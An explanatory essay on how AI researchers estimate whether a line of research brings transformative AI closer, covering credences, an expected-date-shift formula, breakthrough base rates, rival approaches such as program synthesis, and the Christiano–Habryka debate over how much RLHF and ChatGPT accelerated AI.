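# How AI researchers estimate whether a research direction brings transformative AI closer, and what they do with the estimate

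## What it means for a research direction to bring transformative AI closer

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers who expect it often argue about whether a particular line of work will make it arrive sooner. The question applies to new ways of training models and also to tools for inspecting them for faults. Researchers disagree partly because some facts aren't known yet, such as which methods will work, and partly because people use the same words ("this brings AGI closer") for claims of very different strength.

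### The terms

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation that was about to make AI risk a priority. He gave both the rough definition above and a more detailed one, which a system can meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists would do, unaided, to develop a technology that then causes a transition of that size. It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that accounted for over half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. Or it could be something like surveillance or autonomous weapons, advanced enough to cause the transition directly.

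Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can, is a narrower idea than transformative AI. Karnofsky thought an AGI would very probably count as transformative, but that a system without many human abilities could too. His examples include AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up science enormously. He therefore saw many possible paths to transformative AI, some of which do not require copying most of what a human brain does.

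People often take "transformative AI" to mean a smaller change than the term intends. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, attributed this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much milder change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that the industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars did. He also distinguished the time when a change becomes all but certain from the time when most people feel it. He suggested that the industrial revolution's eventual effect may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, though most of it came later. Two people arguing about whether some research brings transformative AI closer can therefore have dates in mind that are decades apart.

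A research direction is a line of work with a shared idea or method. One example is program synthesis, in which a machine searches for computer programs that fit given inputs and outputs. Another is interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a trained model.

Nobody knows where such directions lead, so researchers state their views as credences, which are degrees of belief written as numbers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it and, on a simple account of how credences relate to betting, may reasonably pay up to $80 for a ticket worth $100 if it proves true. The same rule shows why credences have to be consistent with each other. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation would pay $105 for a ticket on each. Exactly one ticket would pay out $100,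 so she would lose $5 whatever happened.

Probability estimates also differ in how likely they are to change with further investigation. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and called that view moderately stable. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would yield an estimate of 1% or more.

### Three claims that sound alike

If a researcher says that her new program-synthesis method brings transformative AI closer, she may mean only that the approach would produce transformative AI with enough effort. This is a claim about the technique, and it can be true of several rival techniques at once.

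She may also mean that the approach will be part of the route people actually take to transformative AI. Airships carried paying passengers across the Atlantic in the 1930s, but mass air travel came with the aeroplane, and better airships would not have brought it sooner. If there are many paths to transformative AI, as Karnofsky thought, developers may get there without relying on most of the workable ones. Even a method they do adopt doesn't bring transformative AI closer if they would have reached it on the same day without that method.

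Or she may mean that doing the work now changes when transformative AI arrives. That depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without her, including other people doing the same work later. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. The telephone was widely adopted, but those filings suggest that someone else would have developed one soon without Bell.

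Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for the next. A striking early result makes it more likely that the method works, but it also attracts competitors, and the more competitors there are, the less the date depends on any one researcher. Someone who argues from "this is obviously the way forward" to "my doing it matters a great deal" has probably overlooked the other people who also find it obvious.

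### The formula

The three claims combine into an estimate of the date shift, meaning how much earlier transformative AI arrives because someone did the work:

**expected date shift = P(works) × P(on the route, given that it works) × lead over whoever would have done it next**

P stands for probability, here a person's credence, and the lead is a length of time. The formula is a weighted average over the possible outcomes. In an invented example, a researcher gives her method a 5% chance of working and, if it works, a 50% chance of being on the route to transformative AI. She thinks she is 60 days ahead of the next group that would have found it.

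| Outcome | Probability | Date shift | Probability × shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method fails | 95% | 0 days | 0 days |
| It works, but transformative AI comes by another route | 2.5% | 0 days | 0 days |
| It works and lies on the route | 2.5% | 60 days | 1.5 days |

Only the last row contributes, and 5% × 50% × 60 days = 1.5 days.

The words "given that it works" help prevent the common mistake of counting the chance of failure twice. If someone asks her only how likely program synthesis is to be on the route, she may answer 2.5%, which already allows for the chance that it fails. Multiplying that answer by 5% again would shrink the estimate to 0.075 days, or under two hours.

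She can now report the same belief in three ways. She can say "there is a 2.5% chance that this brings transformative AI forward by 60 days", "I expect this to bring it forward by a day and a half", or, since she puts 97.5% on a shift of zero, "this will almost certainly make no difference". The first sounds unlikely but dramatic, and the second sounds negligible. A listener who finds one version alarming and another soothing is responding to the wording.

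However, readers can't recover the probability and the lead from the average. A 2.5% chance of 60 days averages 1.5 days, and so does a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,500 days, or a little over four years. A routine efficiency trick with a 90% chance of working, an 80% chance of being on the route and a lead of two days averages 1.44 days. Anyone who thinks a shift twice as long matters more than twice as much needs the probability and the lead as well as their product.

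The zeros in the table are a simplification too, because a failed approach can delay transformative AI by absorbing talented people for years, or hasten it by showing everyone else what to avoid. The lead of 60 days is a guess, best read as the average of a wide range. The formula is mostly useful for locating disagreements. Two researchers who arrive at 1.5 days and 150 days can compare their inputs to see whether they disagree about the method, the route or the competition.

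### Why researchers want to know

Some AI researchers want transformative AI to arrive sooner. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI gave its reasons for building an automated AI researcher: cheaper advanced intelligence for people everywhere, help with alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), and better defences against dangerous AI. It added that these are not necessarily reasons to pursue rapid self-improvement by AI. For someone who accepts the case for speed, bringing the date forward by a day and a half is a small gain on top of whatever else the work achieves.

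Others have favoured faster progress for safety reasons. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* collects arguments against a slowdown, including that faster work now may make progress smoother, that it may force progress to be slower later, and that safety research may go best just before the dangerous systems arrive. These three arguments are conjectures about how progress will unfold, and a person could accept any one and reject the others.

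Some people fear acceleration. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the risks of advanced AI, expects everyone to die if people build AGI before they understand what they are doing. In *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, Soares (2023) asked those pushing the frontier, meaning the most that any AI system can do so far, to stop. He thinks building AGI eventually is imperative, so he was not asking them to stop for good.

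The leading companies have since become interested in controlling the pace too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, presenting his own data and offering to work on shared measures.

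Safety researchers also ask whether a research direction brings transformative AI closer because their own work may do so. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls this side effect a capabilities externality. In its example, a researcher wants a model to score better on some measure of safety. She could raise the score without making the model more capable, or she could raise it in a way that also makes the model more capable in general. The general capability gain in the second case is the externality.

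One of their examples is truthfulness. A model can become more truthful by becoming more honest, better calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right), or more accurate, and greater accuracy is a gain in capability. They argued that training on users' preferences carries a similar risk because users prefer smarter models, though how much learning from human feedback sped up AI progress is still disputed. Their counterexample is anomaly detection, the task of spotting inputs unlike those a model has processed before. They found that researchers could improve the safety score on this task without much gain in general accuracy.

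Hendrycks and Mazeika asked safety researchers to measure a method's effects on both safety and capabilities and to report them together. They did not hold that capabilities are bad in themselves. Such measurements can show that a method makes a model more capable. To estimate how much sooner transformative AI would arrive as a result, someone still has to estimate how the method would contribute to it and how much earlier the method was found than it otherwise would have been.

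### On purpose and by the way

Soares addressed his request to people who advance capabilities "directly and purposefully for its own sake". He accepted that much alignment work may be entangled with capabilities, and he exempted people whose alignment research advances capabilities as a side effect they regret, including those who make the trade-off in ways he would not.

Readers of the post raised two objections to the distinction. One said that it excuses everybody, since anyone who read the request would class their own work under regretted side effects rather than see themselves as the villain. Soares had already granted that some people rationalise in this way, and answered that plenty of others push the frontier openly and can reasonably be asked to stop. Another reader doubted that the two sorts of work can be separated, arguing that good interpretability tools are debugging tools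 and that engineers with good debugging tools build faster. Challenged to name a substantial advance that such research had decisively influenced, a defender of that view offered Hyena Hierarchy, a model design meant to handle much longer texts. Hyena Hierarchy cites interpretability work, which is weak evidence of decisive influence but shows that capabilities researchers read the safety literature.

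The formula doesn't include a researcher's motive, so sixty days of lead count the same whether she wanted them or regretted them. Whether the acceleration was deliberate does determine whom one can ask to stop and what they would give up by stopping. A deliberate accelerator would give up the acceleration, while a safety researcher would also give up the safety result.

One reader gave an example that involves both an incidental effect and a counterfactual. ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, contributed to OpenAI's published account of GPT-4. That account may have inspired AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal through many steps on its own. The reader guessed that this made no more than a few weeks' difference, because other developers were already building similar things. Another reader took the argument further and asked why the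 request would have any effect at all, given that China exists. In the formula, this amounts to setting everyone's lead close to zero.

### The setting in late 2026

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to a September 2026 Reuters story published by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

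The leading companies also have models they have not released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees doubt these models can ever be released safely. Unreleased models make the lead much harder for a researcher outside those companies to judge, because whoever would have done the work next may be a team of AI agents, or may have finished it months ago and told no one.

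Companies make similar judgements about their own information. Before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared in November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

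## Estimating the chance that an approach works

The researcher in the invented example gave her program-synthesis method a 5% chance of working. People mostly make such estimates in one of two ways. Some calculate a base rate from how often comparable breakthroughs have happened. Others examine whether the approach could do what existing methods can't.

### Counting past breakthroughs

In July 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the widely read forecast AI 2027, guessed that the chance of a new breakthrough was "maybe like 8%/yr". He meant an advance that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two, once developers had scaled it up and tinkered with it. His examples were online learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it, and "neuralese", in which a model reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words. He counted the chance that existing methods would be enough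 separately, so the 8% was not his estimate for AGI.

Kokotajlo gave the number without a derivation. Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, suggested estimating it by dividing the number of AI breakthroughs so far by the person-years of research behind them, then applying that rate to the people working now. Herd thought 8% looked low, given how many people have recently joined the field.

To turn a yearly chance into a chance over several years, one multiplies the chances of failure. At 8% a year, the chance of five years without a breakthrough is 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92, or about 66%, which leaves 34% for at least one breakthrough. Over ten years it comes to 57%. (Adding 8% five times gives 40%, which is too high because it counts futures with two breakthroughs twice.)

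This calculation treats every year as equally promising. The results change a lot if the yearly chance drifts:

| Yearly chance of a breakthrough | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 8% every year | 34% | 57% |
| 8% in the first year, then rising by a fifth each year | 47% | 91% |
| 8% in the first year, then falling by a fifth each year | 24% | 31% |

The chance of finding an approach that works would rise if more people looked for one, and fall if the easy ideas were found first. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses both effects in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He thinks they roughly cancel in most fields, because a field gains researchers as its problems get harder. He expects AI to do better than most fields, since its number of researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems are starting to contribute to the research.

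However, it's hard to say how much extra researchers help. One of Kokotajlo's readers proposed a model in which the chance of a breakthrough depends on the total person-years spent. If a company of 1,000 people had an 8% chance a year, the breakthrough would take 12,500 person-years on average. Having ten times as many people would then cut the expected wait from twelve and a half years to fifteen months. That seems too optimistic, because the new people would duplicate each other's work and queue for the same computers. Another reader, discussing a forecast that assumed one major conceptual breakthrough per decade at the research effort of 2010–2020, wanted to count how many novel experiments each researcher runs in a month, which is closer to the process of discovery. AI coding assistants could raise that number without any new hires.

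The count also depends on what qualifies as a breakthrough. Alexander lists six landmarks in the development of modern language models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers of artificial neurons) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and letting models reason at length before answering in 2024. Six in about 75 years is 8% a year, which matches Kokotajlo's figure by coincidence. But four of the six came after 2009, which is four in sixteen years, or 25% a year. If only deep learning and the transformer were big enough to count, the rate is two in sixteen years, or 12.5% a year.

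None of these advances produced superhuman coders within two years, which was Kokotajlo's test for a breakthrough. By that test, the past rate of breakthroughs was zero. Anyone who wants a positive estimate has to count smaller advances and argue that the next one will matter more because far more computing power will be available.

This helps explain why another person in the same discussion put the chance nearer 0.3% a year for 2025 to 2027. He thought methods like online learning would require changes to a model's basic design, which developers couldn't make quickly. Over three years, his rate gives a chance of about 0.9%, compared with 22% for Kokotajlo's. Their estimates could differ this much even if they agreed on every date in Alexander's list, because they disagree about how long it takes to turn a discovery into a product.

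Alexander bases his own estimate on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so he expects the next idea of that size in about nine years, and one as big as deep learning in about sixteen. Under the rule, either could arrive much earlier or later. If something has lasted *t* years, the chance that it ends within another *s* years is *s*/(*t* + *s*). This gives a 25% chance of a successor to the transformer within three years, and the same chance of something on the scale of deep learning within a little over five.

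Spread evenly over the years, Alexander's figures come to roughly 9% and 5% or 6% a year, on either side of Kokotajlo's 8%. But this agreement is weak evidence, because both estimates rest on the same few events. Both also cover any breakthrough by anyone, so a researcher who accepts 34% over five years still has to decide how much of that chance to assign to program synthesis, and she can't work that out from the history of the field.

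### Arguing from the approach itself

François Chollet created Keras, a popular programming library for deep learning, and ARC, a set of puzzles that test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples. He left Google and started the company Ndea with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop to pursue program synthesis. When he announced Ndea in January 2025, he gave it "a small but real chance" of creating AI that learns at least as efficiently as people and keeps improving, as quoted in The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*.

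Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of a later interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, gives a figure of 10–15% for "immediate success". That phrase could mean several things, and machine summaries can get such details wrong.

Training a deep learning system means repeatedly adjusting a huge number of numerical settings to reduce the system's errors. At Ndea, Chollet wants to search instead for the shortest program that explains the data. According to the principle of minimum description length, the shortest model that fits the data is the most likely to hold for new data. If that's right, a system built this way should need far fewer examples to learn and less computing power to run.

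The hard part is finding the program. Small adjustments don't work, since changing one symbol can break a program completely, and the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Ndea is therefore developing a substitute for them called symbolic descent, and Chollet plans to use deep learning to guide the search. The main doubt about Ndea's chances is probably whether this guidance will still work on problems much bigger than puzzles.

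ARC gives mixed evidence. Language models scored under 10% on the original version even as developers made them much larger, which supported Chollet's view that size alone wouldn't be enough. Then OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with more computing power. Chollet called this an important advance but noted that o3 still failed at some simple tasks. AI agents later mastered the second version too, and he has since introduced a third, in which a system must play small games without instructions. Chollet was right that something was missing, but other people supplied much of what was missing by extending language models.

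If Chollet's 10–15% covers about five years and refers to the kind of breakthrough Kokotajlo had in mind, Ndea's approach would account for 29–44% of the 34% chance that Kokotajlo's rate implies for all new ideas together. That's a large share for one small company. Either Chollet expects breakthroughs to come much faster than Kokotajlo does, or he thinks program synthesis is far ahead of its rivals, or he was talking about a smaller success.

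Rival approaches also have supporters. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), has given a 25% chance that "we" will "understand intelligence" by 2030. He may mean knowing enough to build AGI, and "we" may be the whole field or only his colleagues. Jeff Hawkins, whose company Numenta bases its designs on a theory of the brain's cortex, has said optimistically that a thinking machine is a few years away. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, favours systems that learn to predict how the world behaves in a compressed, abstract form. He said that five to ten years was possible "if everything goes great", but added that this almost certainly wouldn't happen.

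One commentator observed that these four men all reject language models as the route to AGI, recommend four different replacements, and think their own could succeed fairly soon. Unless the answer combines their ideas, at least three of them are wrong about the key idea. The commentator found Chollet's criticisms of language models persuasive but doubted his five-year forecast for AGI, and saw no contradiction in that. A good argument that the leading approach will fail makes each alternative slightly more likely to succeed, but it doesn't show which one will.

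Investment doesn't settle whether an approach will work either, because an investor can sensibly back a company with a 5% chance of success if success would pay back the stake a hundred times over. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that LeCun's new company raised over $1 billion, as did one founded by David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind. The head of another start-up, which builds world models (systems that predict how an environment will respond to actions), described today's general-purpose world models as "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". GPT-2 was a 2019 OpenAI language model that gave little hint of how useful its successors would be, so the comparison implies that current world models are limited but that later ones could be far more useful.

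### Could an obscure approach take off suddenly?

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, has made the most detailed case that a neglected approach could become powerful with little warning. He hopes this won't happen soon, because he thinks nobody knows how to make such a system safe.

Byrnes argued in 2025 that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which nobody has found. Groups of people can found companies and grow them to a billion dollars a year without outside help, and he doesn't think language models ever will. He reasons that some learning algorithm must be capable of this, since the brain runs one. The brain's design has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also has to describe the rest of the body, and the same design was enough for farming, science and rockets. Once somebody finds the core, he expects human-level AI to need about as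 much hardware as one gaming graphics card, even for training.

Byrnes also expects superintelligence to follow soon after a brain-like system first does anything impressive. He guesses that this would take between zero and 30 person-years of further research, and at most about two calendar years. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, but a brain-like system would have to start from nothing, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. AlphaZero needed little extra work to get from the level of a good human player to far beyond it. Byrnes thinks the new approach itself is "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

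If Byrnes is right, people can't judge an approach by its demonstrations, because a hopeless idea and the right idea a year before it took off would both produce poor results on toy problems. Such results should then barely change anyone's credence in either direction. This makes his view hard to refute, but it also means enthusiasts for any particular obscure method can't claim much support from it.

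The usual reply is that technologies tend to arrive in a bad version first. Before anyone has the complete brain-like algorithm, somebody will have a partial one that works poorly, and others will notice and improve it. Byrnes concedes that very valuable inventions rarely come from sudden leaps that could have happened many years earlier, though he offers wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as examples of such leaps. He answers that progress would be gradual only if some problem were slow to fix but still let the system do impressive things in the meantime, and he can't think of one.

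Memory and continual learning might work badly at first and improve over years, as one of his critics expects, but that critic also thought usefulness could increase suddenly. If an AI system is right 95% of the time and mistakes are serious, a person has to check everything, so the system saves only a modest amount of work. Once it is reliable enough to go unchecked, almost all of the checking work disappears. A method can therefore improve smoothly while its effect on the world arrives abruptly, so anyone who predicts smooth progress needs to specify what they are measuring.

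People also disagree about whether a hidden core exists. Several designs unlike the transformer now perform about as well as it does. One reader took this as a sign that the remaining gains come mostly from scale. Another replied that the designs might share a limit because they all belong to the same general approach, as Byrnes would predict.

Falling computing costs make a new approach within a decade somewhat more plausible. In the same discussion, one reader estimated that a training run using roughly as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Researchers can now afford experiments on that scale, which may be what a new approach required. But he thought such considerations alone justified a probability of at most about 25% over ten years, less than half of what Kokotajlo's rate implies.

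Alexander makes a different argument, meant to hold even if language models never become AGI. He pictures AI methods as a family tree and points out that AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning, so the missing piece may be closer to today's systems than the phrase "new paradigm" suggests. He also thinks a new approach would catch up quickly. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale it up, and the big computers now exist. If language models stopped improving, he expects the leading companies would spend a few months trying alternatives they already have, and progress would then continue at the old rate.

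Alexander's estimate of a few months is the weak point, because it assumes that one of the existing alternatives is right or nearly right. His own list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning. A gap that long seems unlikely to recur, since far more people are looking now, with far better equipment. But a few months is the best case when nobody can describe what they are looking for.

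### Steady effort and insight

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to* (2012) distinguishes progress by "grind", in which many people do work they broadly know how to do, from progress by insight. People can predict grind tolerably well. Video games come out late but seldom decades late, and thousands of engineers improved computer chips fairly regularly for decades. Armstrong and Sotala thought that copying a brain in detail would also be largely grind.

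The timing of insights is much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. They asked how anyone would estimate the time to a proof, and noted that mathematicians seldom try. They thought AI might be even harder to predict, because the Riemann hypothesis at least has an exact statement, while nobody knows what insights AGI requires.

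On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the hypothesis with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

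Lindy's law would not have predicted this. In November 2025 the conjecture was 166 years old, so the rule gave it a 0.6% chance of being resolved within a year. One miss doesn't discredit the rule, which would have been right about the same conjecture in nearly every earlier year. But the rule could not account for a new kind of mathematician. Kokotajlo's 8% has the same weakness if AI systems start looking for breakthroughs in AI.

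AI might make discoveries depend less on insight and more on routine work. If systems can generate and test ideas in bulk, the wait for an insight depends partly on how much computing power someone buys, which forecasters can track. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis only partly fits this pattern. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge had been drawn to the problem since he was a student. He steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof still required insight, some of it from Claude, and nobody could have predicted its date from trends in computing power alone.

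A missing idea in AI would also be harder to check than the proof was. Lean can confirm a proof in a day, however strange it looks, but to test a new way of building minds, researchers have to train a system, often a large and expensive one. A disappointing result may mean that the idea is wrong or only that they haven't made it work yet. Armstrong and Sotala's other point still holds, since a machine that searches for ideas in bulk needs some way to recognise the right one.

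The proof also bears on Byrnes's argument. To explain how a simple core of intelligence could stay hidden for so long, he pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis was still open despite a $1 million prize, and that its proof might still turn out to be short and elegant. The proof that was found is neither short nor elegant. Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers and gave up after more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Someone may yet find a short proof. For now, the example slightly favours the view that hard problems are solved with enormous amounts of machinery, though a theorem about prime numbers is weak evidence about brains.

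### What AI researchers thought in March 2025

Someone without strong views on these questions could consult a survey of experts. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people. According to The Decoder, 67% of them were academics and 53% came from North America. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

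News coverage presented this as a verdict on language models. Fortune (2025) set it beside LeCun's remark that scaling them up would not produce human-level AI, and said that most academics in the field appeared to agree with him. The question was broader than that, since it concerned all current approaches. It was also narrower, since it concerned scaling them up, and a respondent who expected success from the same methods plus one clever addition could honestly answer "unlikely". (Small changes in the wording of such questions can shift the answers a good deal.)

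The 76% may not refer to all 475 people either. Respondents chose which of the report's topics to answer questions on. Only 31% chose embodied AI (systems that act in the physical world), and AAAI (2025) warned that this group was self-selected. The same caution applies to the figure for AGI, because people who volunteer opinions on a subject often feel strongly about it.

The systems the respondents were judging have improved enormously since then. In 2025 a reader of Byrnes's argument who often works with mathematics complained that o3, then one of the best models, gave him a faulty proof more than 95% of the time when he asked for anything nontrivial. The Riemann proof came the following year. Transformer found little hard evidence in 2026 that scaling was about to stop working, and most leading researchers expect more data and computing to keep improving the best models in the near future.

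This should make people less confident in the majority view of 2025, but it doesn't prove that view wrong. Much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding came from reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a computer can check. People who count that as a current approach will conclude that the majority underestimated current approaches, while people who count it as a new idea can say that scaling alone wasn't enough, as the majority thought. Current approaches still face a harder test on tasks where nobody can easily check the answer, such as running a company for several years.

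The leading companies are themselves unsure whether existing techniques are enough. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks they might reach AGI with some innovation, and puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs. For the researcher with the program-synthesis method, a 50% chance that something is missing is encouraging because it suggests demand for ideas like hers. But she still has to justify her own 5% estimate from the method itself, and some of the best-equipped laboratories are looking for the missing ideas too.

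## Estimating how far one contribution moves the date

The 60-day lead in the invented example looks generous, because well-equipped laboratories are looking for the same missing ideas. Few people have publicly tried to estimate such a figure for their own research. The most detailed attempt came out of an argument in early 2023 between Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until the start of 2021, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong.

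They argued about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer. Developers then train the first model by trial and error to give answers that the second model rates highly.

Christiano took up RLHF for safety reasons. He expected that people would have to steer powerful AI by judging what it does, and he thought researchers needed to build the simple version of this before they could study how it fails. But OpenAI also used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it launched on 30 November 2022. Habryka thought RLHF had brought AGI weeks closer.

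### A few days for four years' work

Christiano made what he called wild guesses about how much his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 affected AI progress. He put himself among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but not in the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

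The figures are consistent. Four years have 1,461 days, and 0.3% of that is 4.4 days. A range of 0.2% to 0.5% gives three to seven days. The ranking is plausible too. If he came 50th, and everyone ahead of him contributed at least 0.3%, the top fifty together contributed at least 15%. That leaves most of the progress to the thousands of others in the field.

However, a gain of 4.4 days by 2020 may grow or shrink before transformative AI arrives. If every advance builds on the one before, the whole field stays 4.4 days ahead. If later progress depends mainly on something with its own timetable, such as the supply of chips, the gain is a fixed amount of progress, which saves only about a day and a half once the field moves three times as fast. An early success that attracts money can also move the date by much more, which is what worried Habryka.

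### From $10 billion to a few weeks

Habryka started with ChatGPT's effect on investment. He thought its success had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and that this amounted to about $10 billion of added investment in AI capabilities. Christiano at first found this totally unreasonable.

When Christiano asked how much money was going into AI altogether, Habryka guessed $200–500 billion for 2023. He put about $100 billion of that in start-ups and other new organisations, and the rest in internal spending by companies like Google and Microsoft. An extra $10 billion is 2–5% of that total. Christiano had been thinking of a narrower category, and was then probably happy to agree.

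Another reader thought Habryka's total was too high. If one big company spent $50 billion a year on AI, with $300,000 in salary and $600,000 in equipment per person, about 55,000 of its 100,000 to 200,000 employees would be working on AI. If the total were smaller, $10 billion would be a larger share of it, but it would also be harder to believe that one product had attracted that much.

The next step is to turn money into time. Christiano guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He gave no derivation, but a simple calculation comes out close to his answer:

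| Extra investment | If progress rises in proportion | If each extra 1% of money gives 0.4% more progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2% for one year | 7 days | 3 days |
| 5% for one year | 18 days | 7 days |
| 2% for two years | 15 days | 6 days |
| 5% for two years | 37 days | 15 days |

The 0.4 is invented, but a discount of this kind is reasonable because extra money pays partly for duplicated work and second-choice projects. Christiano's figures match the right-hand column, where the one to two weeks corresponds to an increase that lasts about two years. He also thought ChatGPT had accelerated AI in ways other than investment. Overall, he estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

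Habryka's overall estimate was 8–16 weeks. He thought each dollar that ChatGPT attracted was three to five times as harmful as the average dollar spent on AI, since much of the money would go directly towards AGI. He had previously guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications accelerates AGI a tenth as much as one spent on AGI research. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives only three to ten weeks. Habryka got the rest from his belief that new investment draws in more investment, and from a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much fiercer.

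He also raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% after Reuters reported its user figures, which would bring the original $10 billion to $15 billion. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch, faster than any consumer app before it. The user figures were good evidence that ChatGPT was a big event, but they didn't measure how long the world would have waited for something similar.

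Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact, which comes to four to eight weeks. Christiano's estimate of a few days covered only his own effect, and many people developed RLHF. If he accounts for a tenth of it, his share of Habryka's figure is three to six days. The two may therefore have roughly agreed about Christiano's effect while disagreeing about RLHF's.

### Whether others would have done it

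The lead depends on replaceability, meaning how soon someone else would have done the same work. Christiano was sure that somebody else would have developed RLHF, and he thought they would have done so once it became commercially valuable. His group worked on it before then.

Christiano's main example was John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and moved to language models after GPT-3 did well. Christiano thought Schulman would obviously have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without help from safety researchers. In May 2024, Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had been unsure about language models after GPT-2 and had redirected his team after GPT-3.

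Habryka didn't think Schulman counted as someone else. Schulman also cared about safety, and Habryka guessed that he would have left RLHF alone if someone had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka wanted to see an unconnected team do the same work. Anthropic had done it, but many of its people came from OpenAI. He also pointed out that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without a rival getting there first. (The gap was actually about two and a half years, which helps his argument.)

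Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, develops this point from his time at DeepMind and OpenAI. Safety-minded researchers were deeply involved in all three of the ChatGPT-like systems that companies developed in 2022. Geoffrey Irving, who led work on DeepMind's system, Sparrow, had previously run the RLHF work on language models at OpenAI. According to Ngo, researchers at each company told themselves that someone else would do the work anyway, but that "someone else" was mainly other safety researchers with the same excuse.

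Suppose three laboratories with safety-minded staff would finish a technique in January, February and March, and no other laboratory would finish it until the following January. If only the first laboratory drops out, the technique arrives a month later. If only the second or third drops out, the date doesn't change. If all three drop out, the technique arrives a year later. Each laboratory can correctly say that its own effect was a month or less, although together they brought the technique forward by a year.

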